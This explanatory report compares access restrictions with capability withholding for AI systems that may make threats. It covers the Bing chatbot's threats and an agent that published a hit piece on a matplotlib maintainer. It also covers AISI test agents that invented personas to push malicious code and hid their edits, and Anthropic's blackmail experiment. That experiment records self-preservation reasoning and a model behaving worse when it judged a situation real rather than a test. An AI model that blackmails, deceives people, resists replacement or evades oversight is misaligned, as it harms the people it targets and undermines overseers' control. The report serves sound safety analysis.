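# Letting an AI system make only threats it cannot carry out, or withholding dangerous capabilities: the design options and their trade-offs

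## Two ways to limit a system that may threaten people

An AI system that writes text can write a threat, a message saying that harm will follow, usually unless the recipient does something. The people responsible for such a system can limit the danger in two broad ways. They can leave the model's abilities alone and restrict what it can reach, so that it cannot carry out any threat it makes. Or they can withhold the dangerous ability, either by keeping it out of the model or by keeping the capable model away from most users. An organisation can do both, but the two approaches fail in different ways, and the choice is hardest when nobody can tell why the system wrote the threat.

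Suppose a company has an AI assistant do routine office work, including reading mail, sending messages, paying invoices and deleting files. A manager writes to a colleague that she means to replace the assistant with a rival product. The assistant then drafts a message threatening to send her private correspondence to all staff and delete the finance folder unless she drops the plan. This example is invented, but AI models have resorted to blackmail in controlled experiments. Whether the manager is in any danger depends on facts outside the draft: whether the assistant can delete the finance folder, whether the model has the skill to get round a lock if someone has locked it, and whether anything in the model tends towards doing so.

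### From text to action

The core of the assistant is a language model, a program that continues text, and it produces threats the same way it produces any other text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software that runs the model picks a token, often by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. If the sequence ends "Unless you cancel the contract, I will", the model might give "send" a probability of 0.3 and "resign" 0.05 (both figures are made up). The token the software picks then affects the probabilities of the tokens after it.

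The probabilities come from training. The developer first adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts a very large body of text well, and then trains it further towards the behaviour the developer wants. The text includes novels, news reports and court records, which contain many threats, so the model learns to compose threats with almost no extra training.

The model can delete a file only if the company connects it to tools. The company describes each tool in the model's input, and the model can then write a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and fills in the details. Ordinary software outside the model reads the call and carries it out. For example, if the model writes a call to the delete tool with the finance folder as its target, the software deletes the folder and adds the result to the model's input. Because the model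 only writes the call, the company can add a check that refuses it before the software runs it. This check can work without anyone knowing why the model wrote the call.

A chatbot without tools produces text for a person, who decides what to do with it. An agent is a model run in a loop in which it chooses and takes actions through tools, and no one has to see each step. The office assistant reads an invoice, looks up the supplier with the accounts tool, reads the result, calls the payment tool, and continues until the task is complete or the software stops the loop.

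Definitions of "agent" vary widely. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) collects several, including Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's from 1995, which covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, and so includes a thermostat. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the harder the goals it can achieve, the more complex the environments it can work in, the better it adapts to the unexpected, and the more it can do with little human supervision. Tools can make a model more agentic by this measure. According to the paper, browsing helps a model adapt, and running code helps it work independently. The same model can therefore be a chatbot in one product and an agent in another, depending on its tools.

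### Capability, access and intent

Capability is a model's knowledge and what it can do with suitable tools. Access is the data, tools and communication channels that a particular deployment gives it. Intent is a disposition to cause harm, as a means or an end, and does not imply consciousness. Each can change without the other two changing.

One way is to limit the system's access. The company disconnects the delete tool and routes all outgoing mail to a folder that a clerk reviews. The model's weights don't change, so it keeps the same knowledge and tendencies and can still write the threat. But it can no longer delete files in the finance folder or email the staff mailing list by itself.

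Now suppose the company restores the tools and installs a version of the model from which the developer has removed all skill at breaking into computer systems. The assistant has the same access as before and, if the removal changed nothing else, any disposition to coerce remains. It can no longer break into a mailbox that the company has locked, but it can still delete the finance folder, because using a delete tool takes no special skill. Withholding capabilities works poorly in this example because the assistant could do most of the harm to the manager with abilities the company wanted it to have. Removing a capability is more effective where the harm depends on rare knowledge, as it does with biological weapons.

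A developer can change intent alone by leaving the model's skills and tools in place and training it further, so that when it reads that it will be replaced, it keeps working or refers the matter to a supervisor. The model could still write a convincing threat for a training course on workplace bullying, but it would be less likely to use one against the manager.

Researchers often speak of a model's propensities, meaning its tendencies of any kind. Intent, as the term is used here, covers only the harmful ones. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) presents a mathematical model for measuring propensities and reports that considering them alongside capabilities improves predictions of how well a system performs. In one of its examples, a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion, a difference that a test of skill alone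 would miss.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, is the closest published match to the three-way split. It separates "intrinsic" factors, which are capabilities and propensities, from "extrinsic" ones, which it divides more finely than the word "access" does. Affordances are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that the environment offers, and permissions are the authorisations to use them. In the office, the connection to the payment system is an affordance, and a rule that the assistant may pay only known suppliers is a permission. The third extrinsic factor is the deployment context, meaning the use and the setting, since the same assistant can do more damage in a power company than in a stationery shop.

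They then concentrate on the extrinsic factors, because we have a limited understanding of how capabilities and propensities contribute to a loss of control. This is much of the case for restricting access, since a company can list the tools it has connected to a model more reliably than it can list the model's dispositions.

The vocabulary is not settled, and usage of "capability" varies the most. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, uses the word for the actions a system can carry out by itself with its tools and resources. By that definition, the assistant loses a capability when the company disconnects the payment tool, whereas in this report's terms it loses access and the model keeps its capability.

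Capability, access and intent are also harder to separate over months of use than at a single moment, because a system can use its capabilities to gain access. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that is barred from taking some action but allowed to send email, and that persuades a person to take the action for it. In the office, the assistant might send a clerk a polite note asking them to clear out the finance folder. Stix and colleagues likewise want deployers to plan for future, highly advanced systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances and permissions. An assistant that reads everyone's mail may also come across a password. The list of tools the company connected on the first day is therefore a minimum estimate of what the assistant can reach.

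### The options and who can apply them

Shavit and colleagues distinguish three parties around an agent. The developer trains the model. The deployer builds and runs the product that uses it, which includes writing the model's standing instructions and routing its calls to tools. The user starts a session and sets the goals. In the example, an AI company is the developer, the employer is the deployer (perhaps together with a software vendor), and the staff are the users. Roles can overlap, as when an organisation trains a bought model further on its own data and so takes on part of the developer's role.

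| Option | What it changes | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox: a confined computing environment that blocks effects outside its boundary | Access | The deploying organisation; the developer, during training and testing; a user who runs the agent on their own machine |
| Permissions: rules, enforced outside the model, on which data and tools it may use and how | Access | The deploying organisation; users, for the accounts and files they connect |
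| Approval gate: a point at which an action waits until a person allows it | Access, which now depends on a human decision | The deploying organisation builds it; users often give the approval, and may be able to choose which actions need it |
| Withholding: keeping a capability out of a model, or keeping the capable model or function from most users | Capability, or who can use it | The developer; the deploying organisation in part, by choosing a weaker model or switching a function off |
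| Training the model's dispositions | Intent | The developer, or an organisation that trains the model further |

The employer can set up a sandbox, permissions and an approval gate without the developer's help or any knowledge of the model's weights. It has much less control over the model's capability and intent, which it influences mainly by choosing which model to buy. If the developer removes a skill or trains out a tendency, the change applies to every customer who uses that version, while the employer's permissions protect only the employer's own systems.

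Developers can withhold dangerous capabilities by changing the model or by restricting who can use it. To change the model, they can filter dangerous material out of the training data or train the model to lose what it has learned (unlearning). If they instead release a capable model only to selected customers, those customers get it with its dangerous capabilities intact and still have to decide what it may access.

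Several parties can often prevent the same accident. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, only for it to buy an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval, and the user could have made the purchases himself. Even the airline could have required a human's consent. Shavit and colleagues point out that with so many possible safeguards, each party can blame the others. In the office, the company's bank, like the airline, could ask a person to confirm each transfer. But a supplier who receives a threat from the assistant may have no control over any of these safeguards.

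### Where the distinction comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known version of this division in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which considers a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than people. Its developer needs it to carry out his wishes, as an employer needs an employee to, but cannot rely on watching how it behaves. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, divides Bostrom's remedies into "capability control", which limits what the AI can do, and "motivation selection", which shapes what it wants to do. According to an account published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom held that developers would have to put either kind in place before a machine became superintelligent, because it might be impossible to constrain afterwards.

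Restricting access and withholding capabilities are both forms of capability control. Bostrom calls the first boxing, which means keeping contact between the AI and the outside world to a minimum. He calls limiting the AI's abilities or information stunting. A boxed AI still needs some contact with the world to be useful, and small interactions are hard to eliminate. A stunted AI has to be weak enough to be safe but strong enough to be useful, and a strong one may infer a great deal from little information. Capability control also includes incentives for the AI to cooperate and tripwires, which are hidden tests that trigger a shutdown if the AI crosses some boundary.

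*Superintelligence 14*, the next summary in the series, gives Bostrom's conclusion that the right set of methods depends on the situation. One combination it mentions is physical containment along with goals too narrow to motivate the AI to escape.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an especially restricted design, an "oracle" that acts on the world only by answering questions. They found considerable difficulties even with this design. An assistant that pays invoices and deletes files is not restricted in this way.

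The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, applies the same concerns to systems already in use. Its section on hazardous capabilities starts from three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at the task). AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one narrow domain but has neither autonomy nor generality. A robotic lawn mower has only autonomy. A future self-driving car better than any human driver would have both autonomy and intelligence, but the risk of losing control of it would be negligible because its scope would be narrow. The Consensus describes systems that combine all three properties as the hardest to align or control, and it proposes research on limiting each one.

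They list sandboxing under limited autonomy and unlearning under limited generality. In the terms used above, a sandbox limits access and unlearning limits capability. Limiting intelligence also restricts capability, though in a more ordinary way. Many tasks do not need the strongest model, so a user can match the model to the difficulty and danger of the job. The company could let a small model sort the invoices and keep a stronger one, without the payment and delete tools, for questions that need it.

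## What a threat needs, and what an empty threat still does

A message saying that harm will follow is a threat only if it conveys that the sender, or someone acting with the sender, will cause the harm. The assistant's draft to the manager does this. The draft also sets a condition, as most threats do, though "I will ruin you" is a threat without one. Whether a message is a threat depends only on what it conveys. It can be a threat even if the sender has no disposition to do the harm, or lacks the means to do it, which makes the threat empty.

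### Warnings, predictions, fiction and instructions

A warning also concerns future harm, but the harm would come from something other than the speaker. "If you delete that folder, the tax office will fine you" is a warning, because the assistant has no say in what the tax office does. A prediction need not involve the recipient's choices, as in "this supplier will probably be bankrupt by spring".

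Some sentences could be either a warning or a threat. Suppose the assistant writes, "If you don't correct this invoice, I will report it to the auditor." If the company has told it to report every false invoice, the assistant is telling the manager what will happen under a rule she can look up, which is closer to a warning. If it mentions the auditor only after reading that it will be replaced, and offers to keep quiet if it is kept on, it is making a threat. Someone who sees only that message can't tell which it is.

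In role-play, everyone involved understands that a threat isn't meant. An employee who writes thrillers might ask the assistant for a ransom note, and nobody who reads it in the chat will be afraid. If the assistant then emails the note to a supplier, the supplier receives a threat, because the supplier doesn't know it is fiction. A filter that searches for menacing words would flag the note in both places.

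Other harmful text, such as instructions for making a poison or a message encouraging a distressed person to harm themselves, doesn't threaten anyone. The harm comes through what the reader does. A threat can frighten people even if every word of it is false, but instructions are dangerous only if they are correct, which depends on the model's capability. Disconnecting the model's tools can make a threat empty, but it doesn't make a correct recipe less dangerous. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) describes a system that blocks an agent's dangerous tool calls, and places dangerous advice in plain text outside its scope.

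### What makes a threat work

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard account of threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He described a threat as an attempt to change someone's choice by changing what they expect, in which the sender announces an act he would rather not perform when the time comes. For example, a blackmailer who publishes compromising letters loses his hold over the victim and risks arrest, and by then he gains nothing from it. The victim can work this out and so has reason to doubt him. The sender has to overcome that doubt, for instance by making it impossible beforehand to back down. If the sender would want to do the act anyway, Schelling called the announcement a warning, using the word more narrowly than people usually do.

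A threat, whether it comes from a person or an AI system, has to reach the recipient and make sense to them, so a person who never reads the message cannot give in to it. If the recipient does give in, the sender never has to carry out the threat. The sender needs the means to do so only if the recipient refuses and the sender then follows through.

A small calculation shows where belief comes in. Let *c* be what giving in would cost the recipient, *h* the harm named in the threat, and *p* the probability, in the recipient's own estimate, that the harm will follow a refusal. If giving in would certainly prevent the harm, a recipient who weighs only these quantities gives in when

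*p* × *h* > *c*.

Suppose keeping the old assistant would cost the manager $2,000, and she would pay $50,000 to keep her letters private (both figures are invented). She gives in if she thinks the chance of exposure is above 4%.

The inequality does not include the assistant's real access. If the company has cut off every channel, the true chance of exposure is zero, but *p* is the manager's estimate of that chance, and it falls to zero only if she knows about the restriction and trusts it. The company can therefore weaken an empty threat by truthfully telling its staff exactly what the assistant cannot do. A supplier who receives the same threat has not heard this explanation and would have no way to check it.

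The calculation assumes that giving in ends the matter, but a blackmailer still knows the secret afterwards and can make another demand. It also leaves out the fright itself and the time the manager spends finding out whether the threat is real.

The usual reasons for doubting a human blackmailer also do not apply well to an AI system. A person could lose his job, reputation and freedom. The manager would find it hard to name anything the assistant could lose, or to tell whether it considers losses at all. She might therefore dismiss the message as a malfunction, or she might find it more alarming because nothing obvious would deter the assistant. Schelling's theory does not predict which reaction would be more common.

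### What the office assistant would need

The threats open to the assistant differ widely in what it would need to carry them out.

| The assistant threatens to | Carrying it out takes | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Show the manager's letters to her colleagues | The contents of the letters and one channel to one colleague | Keeping the letters from it, or closing every channel |
| Accuse her of something she never did | One channel to someone who might believe it | Closing every channel |
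| Delete the finance folder | The right to delete files there, and no backup if the loss is to last | Removing the right, or keeping a backup out of its reach |
| Pay company money to a stranger | The payment tool, and rules loose enough to accept the new payee | A fixed list of payees |
| Read a mailbox that the company has locked | A password, or the skill to break in and a connection to the mail server | Cutting the connection; a model without the skill, if it has no password |
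| Stop running the payroll | Nothing except the company's dependence on it | Another way to run the payroll |
| Have someone injure her | A person willing to do it, and a way to reach that person | Closing every channel |
| Frighten her | The chat window | Ending the conversation, or stopping the message before she reads it |

A threat to delete files is the simplest case for the company, because deleting the files and sending the threat are separate acts. A threat to stop payroll is unusual, because taking the payroll tool away from the assistant would itself stop payroll. The company needs another way to run payroll before it can treat that threat as empty.

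A blackmailer carries out a threat by sending a message. He sends a demand to one person and, if she refuses, sends the secret to someone else. An assistant that can read a manager's letters and send email can use email for both the demand and the disclosure, even if it can't change files or move money. A company can prevent this by setting permissions so that no assistant can both read secrets and send messages.

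The channel may be easy to overlook. If several people share the assistant and it keeps notes between sessions, it could reveal the letters in a chat with a colleague, without any mail tool, by bringing them up when the colleague asks about something else. It is less reassuring that an assistant can only talk if it remembers information about everyone in the office and talks to all of them than if it talks to one person and retains nothing.

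### Bing's chatbot, 2023

The argument that a system is harmless because it cannot act held up fairly well in an early public case. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users, and within days it was threatening some of them. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, had published the chatbot's confidential instructions. When he asked what it thought of him, it found his posts through web search and told him that it would probably put its own survival before his. It later said that it could expose his personal information and ruin his chances of a job or a degree. The philosopher Seth Lazar recorded the chatbot telling him that it could blackmail and ruin him, before it deleted the message. *Time* magazine reported both exchanges that month. Microsoft attributed the behaviour to very long conversations and capped their length.

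The chatbot could search the web and reply on the user's screen, but it had no tool for publishing anything or for writing to a university or an employer. Its threats were therefore empty, and the argument holds to the extent that none of the harms it named came about.

But von Hagen and Lazar were deliberately testing the chatbot, knew roughly what it was, and posted the exchanges online. An anxious user who had come to Bing for a recipe and saw their own name and place of study in a threat would have had much less reason to dismiss it. The search tool made threats more believable by supplying true details about their targets, but it did not make the chatbot any more able to carry them out.

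### The agent that attacked a maintainer, 2026

Three years later, an agent with ordinary tools did some of what Bing's chatbot had only talked about. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and helps decide which changes go into it. In February 2026 he turned down a change from an agent called MJ Rathbun, because the project requires every new contribution to have a human behind it who understands the code. Shambaugh (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then looked into his past contributions, searched the web for personal information and published an article that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition and presented invented details as fact. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who wrote about the case that week, the agent replied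 to the rejection with a link to the article.

The agent published its accusation without first threatening to, and the article itself made no conditional threat. Shambaugh reads the article as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The agent needed only a blog and an account on the code-hosting site GitHub, and it had both for its normal work. Its anonymous operator, who came forward later, had put it on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts. Shambaugh reports that this setup protected the operator's personal data from leaking, but it did not protect Shambaugh's reputation.

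The attack failed as coercion because matplotlib never accepted the code, but it may still have done some damage. Shambaugh's impression is that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its article instead of to his account or the full discussion. Nobody has checked this with a count. The news site Ars Technica then published a story containing quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him, and later withdrew it. Shambaugh had answered the agent's article within a day, and he thinks his answer has worked for now.

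Shambaugh explains that he had already identified MJ Rathbun as an AI agent by the time its article appeared, so he did not read the 1,100 words of abuse as the work of an obsessive person who might come after him physically. Someone who took MJ Rathbun for a human could reasonably have feared that from the same words, even though the agent could not physically hurt anyone.

People still disagree about how far a person directed the agent. The operator described the agent as a social experiment and denied ordering the article or reading it beforehand. The operator also claimed to have mostly sent messages of five to ten words, and to have told the agent to "act more professional" only after the complaints began. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posing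 as an AI wrote it.

Most of Shambaugh's evidence for the first possibility is circumstantial. The agent was active on GitHub for 59 hours without a real break, and the article appeared about eight hours in. The agent produced long posts one after another, faster than a person could have researched and written them. It later published an apology and attacked nobody else, which does not look like trolling. The file that set its personality contained an instruction not to "stand down" and described it as a god of scientific programming, but contained no instruction to be malicious. Shambaugh cannot say how much of that file the operator wrote and how much the agent added, because the software lets an agent edit its own personality file.

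However, nobody can verify the anonymous operator's claims, and the only available activity logs are the public ones on GitHub. The operator could have sent instructions at any time during those 59 hours. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also notes that the operator has not explained why the agent kept running for six days after the article appeared.

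Shambaugh thinks the answer changes little, because the agent was willing to do it either way, and a person directing a hundred such agents could attack thousands of people. A reader who signed as "ag" objected beneath his post that it matters a great deal who did it, because the uncertainty lets people pass off their own bad behaviour as a machine's mistake. Both have a point. The damage to Shambaugh was the same whoever was behind it, and a blog was enough to cause it. But until the logs and the history of that file become available, the case is poor evidence for learning about the agent's intent or holding somebody responsible.

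Shambaugh also asks how many people would pay $10,000 to keep an affair secret, and how many would pay to avoid a false accusation. A blackmailer who is willing to lie doesn't need a real secret, so keeping sensitive files away from an agent doesn't protect against threats of false accusation.

### Fake identities in a government test, 2026

In the matplotlib case the agent wrote in its own name, but an agent in a test that July wrote under several false ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

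In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It had no authority to approve the change, so it looked up the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to pressure one maintainer into accepting the code. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

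The challenge came from Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas. In a Reuters report republished by Carrier Management (2026), Demir says he took his opponent for a human "because it was clearly lying to me". One account insisted the code was harmless, and another, posing as an engineer in Germany, agreed. Their arguments made him wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude, from the same company as the model he was arguing with, to check his suspicion, and then held his ground.

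AISI does not report that the agent threatened anyone, but the case shows that what an agent "cannot" do may depend on a person's decision. The agent could not add code to the project as long as the maintainer kept refusing. Shavit and colleagues had imagined an agent that gets around a ban by persuading a person to act for it, and this agent tried that with strangers. A threat is another way of getting a person to act. If a company gives its office assistant no right to delete the finance folder, the assistant could still get the folder deleted by frightening a clerk who has that right.

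We can infer little from this case about a chatbot that can only answer its user. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters developers normally use to block misuse. The agent did not break out of its sandbox. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, cites the institute's technical report as showing that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible by legitimate means, although agents misbehaved in other runs where they had what they needed. Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that these conditions do not reflect ordinary use.

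AISI cautions that it saw only a few events and is unsure when the agent understood that the people were real. It found no real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant because there was no technical barrier. Demir happened to be looking through GitHub because he wanted to improve his résumé.

### How far text moves people

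Demir, Shambaugh and the maintainer all held out, but three people with technical knowledge are a poor guide to how everyone else would respond. An experiment gives better evidence. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from AISI and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

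The donations are the more telling result, because donors gave up money in response to some text, and people can agree with an argument without acting on it. The clerk who can delete the finance folder would give up less by deleting it, since clearing out a folder is part of the job.

Still, donating to charity is very different from complying with a threat. The donors had no reason to be afraid, and they were doing something most people approve of. Fear might make people comply more readily, or it might make them report the threat to the IT department. The experiment does show that a system that can only converse can change what people do, which refutes the general claim that such a system is harmless. It did not measure how often a threat from an AI would work.

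### Threats in American law

American law takes a similar view of empty threats. The First Amendment protects most speech, but not what the courts call true threats. In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), which concerned a state law against burning crosses to intimidate people, the Supreme Court described these as statements meant to communicate a serious intention to commit unlawful violence against a particular person or group. The speaker need not intend to carry out the threat. The Court said the ban protects people from fear and the disruption it causes, as well as from the violence itself. The first two reasons also apply when the speaker is bluffing.

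In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court considered what a speaker must know before the state can punish him for a threat. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages over two years to a singer he had never met. She blocked him repeatedly, and he opened new accounts. She became afraid to go out alone and cancelled performances. The Court held that whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it, which is close to Schelling's view. To punish the speaker, however, the state must show that he was at least reckless, meaning he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence. Colorado had convicted Counterman without proving that, so the Court set the judgment aside.

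Neither case involved a machine. Recklessness is a state of mind, so a prosecutor would need a person who had it, such as a user who had the model write the message, or conceivably a deployer who knew its assistant was threatening people and left it running. Even then, the office assistant's own message would not fit the definition of a true threat well, because a true threat concerns violence and the assistant threatened to expose letters and delete files. Federal extortion law covers threats to property and reputation sent across state lines, but only where the sender means to extort money or something else of value, and the assistant demanded only that the manager not replace it.

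## What a threatening message shows about intent

A court can examine a person's grievance against the recipient of his threat and what he did next. When an AI system writes a threat, the message and the records around it are usually the only evidence, and several quite different processes could have produced the same words.

### Rival explanations

The office assistant may be pursuing a goal when it drafts a threat to the manager who plans to replace it. If so, some computation inside the model links the threat to a result, such as staying in service, and the model writes the threat because of that link. The model would then have intent in the ordinary sense.

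The model may instead be continuing a familiar story. Its input contains a machine that people are about to switch off, a compromising secret and a deadline. Its training text included many stories with these elements, and a threat is a likely next event in such a story.

A model can write a threat by imitation, without scheming. People who stand to lose something plead, bargain and sometimes threaten, and a model trained on what they wrote may reproduce the pattern. It may also pick up the tone of frantic emails it has just read.

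An assistant may also write a threat because a user openly asked for it, or because an outsider hid an instruction in an email that the assistant read. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a user planned to blackmail a fellow board member into a vote, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help.

A model may make a threat because it is following a dramatic plot or because it is pursuing a goal, but these explanations overlap. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) compares the assistant to a character that the language model writes about, as a novelist would. A character can have goals, and if the software gives the model an email tool, the character's emails reach real people. A threat that comes from a story can therefore do as much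 damage as any other. The explanation still matters for predicting future threats. A model that follows dramatic plots should misbehave mostly in dramatic situations, while one that pursues a goal should do so wherever a threat would help, even in mundane situations.

### What would tell them apart

How far a threat should raise anyone's estimate of harmful intent depends on how often the same model would write it without such intent. By Bayes' rule,

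odds of intent after the threat = odds before × P(threat | intent) / P(threat | no intent).

A threat written in a situation designed to draw one out is weaker evidence that a model is disposed to make threats than the same threat written during ordinary invoicing. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an observer initially sees a 5% chance that a model has this disposition, and that a model with it would write the threat in 80% of such situations. If a model without it would write the threat in 40% of them, because the situation reads like a thriller, the observer's estimate rises only to about 10%. If a model without it would do so in only 2%, as might be the case with invoicing, the estimate rises to about 68%.

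An experimenter can also change one thing at a time and see whether the threat goes away.

| Explanation | A change that should stop the threat | A change that should matter little |
|---|---|---|
| Goal pursuit | Making the threat useless, or offering an honest route to the same result | Different names, a flatter tone |
| Familiar story | Removing the drama, or casting the AI as a well-behaved character | Making the threat useless while the plot stays the same |
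| Imitation | Rewriting the surrounding emails calmly | A different assigned goal |
| A user's prompting | Removing the request or hidden instruction | Anything that leaves the request in place |

Many models also write out reasoning before they act. Like the threat itself, this reasoning is text the model generates, and it may not reflect the process that produced the action. Lynch and colleagues use it cautiously, alongside what the model appeared to believe, which alternatives it had and how it behaved in slightly altered runs.

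### Anthropic's blackmail experiment, 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on whether agents would turn against the companies using them. It tested models available at the time, and newer ones have behaved differently.

Each model played Alex, an agent that read all of a fictional company's email and could send messages without human approval. In the main version, its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. The emails showed that the company was moving to a global strategy and that a new executive, Kyle, would replace Alex later that day with a system that had the opposite goal. They also showed that Kyle was having an affair. The instructions told the model to think carefully about its next steps but did not suggest blackmail.

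Anthropic deliberately closed off the alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the rest of the board could not be reached, and that any successor would think as Kyle did. The researchers also kept rewriting the prompts to make two of their own models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, more likely to misbehave. They then tested 16 models from several developers, with 100 samples per condition. Another Claude model classified the transcripts, with some help from simple text matching.

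| Model | Blackmail with goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail with replacement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0 | about 0 |

No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a goal conflict nor a planned replacement. Some models could still have a low rate of blackmail, since a model with a true rate of 3% would produce none in 100 runs about one time in 20. The results also depend on the prompt's wording, as a small addition raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate to 12%.

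The models sometimes disclosed the affair instead of threatening to. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote to Kyle's wife about it in a message disguised as an automated security alert. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told the entire staff. In a separate demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 operated an email program on a real computer. It listed five options, including accepting the shutdown and asking for a discussion, then sent Kyle a message that set a seven-minute deadline and only hinted at the affair.

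Anthropic also tried forbidding the behaviour by adding three rules to Claude Opus 4's instructions, one of which barred the model from spreading information about personal affairs or using it as leverage. The model still resorted to blackmail in 37% of runs with these explicit rules, down from 96% without them. Such rules only make blackmail less likely, whereas removing the email tool makes it impossible for the model to send emails.

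Anthropic acknowledged that real deployments usually offer more options than blackmail or failure. It also noted that the prompts put the important facts side by side, which may have produced a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the storytelling rule that a gun shown in the first act must go off later. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use, did not expect these situations to be common, and found no tendency to blackmail people spontaneously.

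### Motive or plot

In *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, the law professor Salib (2025) argues that the models' harmful acts were purposeful in a behaviourist sense, which makes no claim about whether the models experience anything. His best evidence is that models blackmailed at very high rates when they faced replacement and never when nothing was at stake. This evidence doesn't rely on the models' written reasoning.

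This comparison refutes the idea that the models blackmailed simply because they had come across a secret. It doesn't show whether they were pursuing a goal or acting out a story. When Anthropic removed the planned replacement and the goal conflict, it removed both the motive for blackmail and the plot leading up to it, so both explanations predict the blackmail rates of zero.

A second scenario gives better evidence for goal pursuit. Alex worked for a military contractor, and what looked like a rival company asked it for secret blueprints. Anthropic guaranteed Alex's position and made clear that a leak would not increase its influence, so self-preservation could not be the motive. Every model leaked the blueprints in some runs, from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100% for three others. Claude Opus 4 was tested with four pairs of opposite goals and leaked under all eight, at rates between 2%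 and 84%. The lowest rate came with an instruction to put ethical principles first. Leaking in service of opposite goals looks like goal pursuit, though the goals came from the prompt.

The blackmail rates suggest that the explanation also differs between models. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to about zero when Anthropic removed the assigned goal, so the goal seems to have been essential to its blackmail. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86% of runs, even though the emails said its replacement had the same priorities. In their reasoning, some models distrusted that description, and others wrote that self-preservation was critical or cited ethical rules that did not exist. Anthropic suspects the cause is a mixture of a drive for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up.

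The philosopher Mariana Lins Costa (2026) argues that researchers project categories such as "intention" onto AI systems without examining them, and that this affects how they build their tests and read the results. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming" (covertly pursuing the wrong goals) with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They warn against attributing too many human traits to AI systems, relying on anecdotes and working without a strong theory. The warning about anecdotes applies more to the widely quoted blackmail messages than to the blackmail rates, which come with a control condition. It is harder to answer the criticism about theory, because Anthropic described the models as intentionally choosing harm without a test that could distinguish intention from plausibly continuing a story.

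### When the model suspects a test

If a model can tell that it is being tested, its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere. Anthropic examined this by telling Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. In 500 runs, the model wrote that the situation was real 21.4% of the time and that it was a test 64.8% of the time, and took no position in the rest. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it called real, compared with 6.5% of those it called a test.

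The model behaved worse in runs where it wrote that the situation was real and people could get hurt, so the experiment may understate the danger. Anthropic mentions this possibility but doesn't claim to know what the model believed. The runs were grouped by what the model wrote rather than at random, and whatever led it to write that the situation was real may also have led it towards blackmail. For example, it may have been continuing the text as a thriller in which the hero has just confirmed the danger, rather than answering an exam question. The difference between the groups does count against the comforting idea that the model blackmailed mainly because it recognised a test and gave the examiners the drama they wanted.

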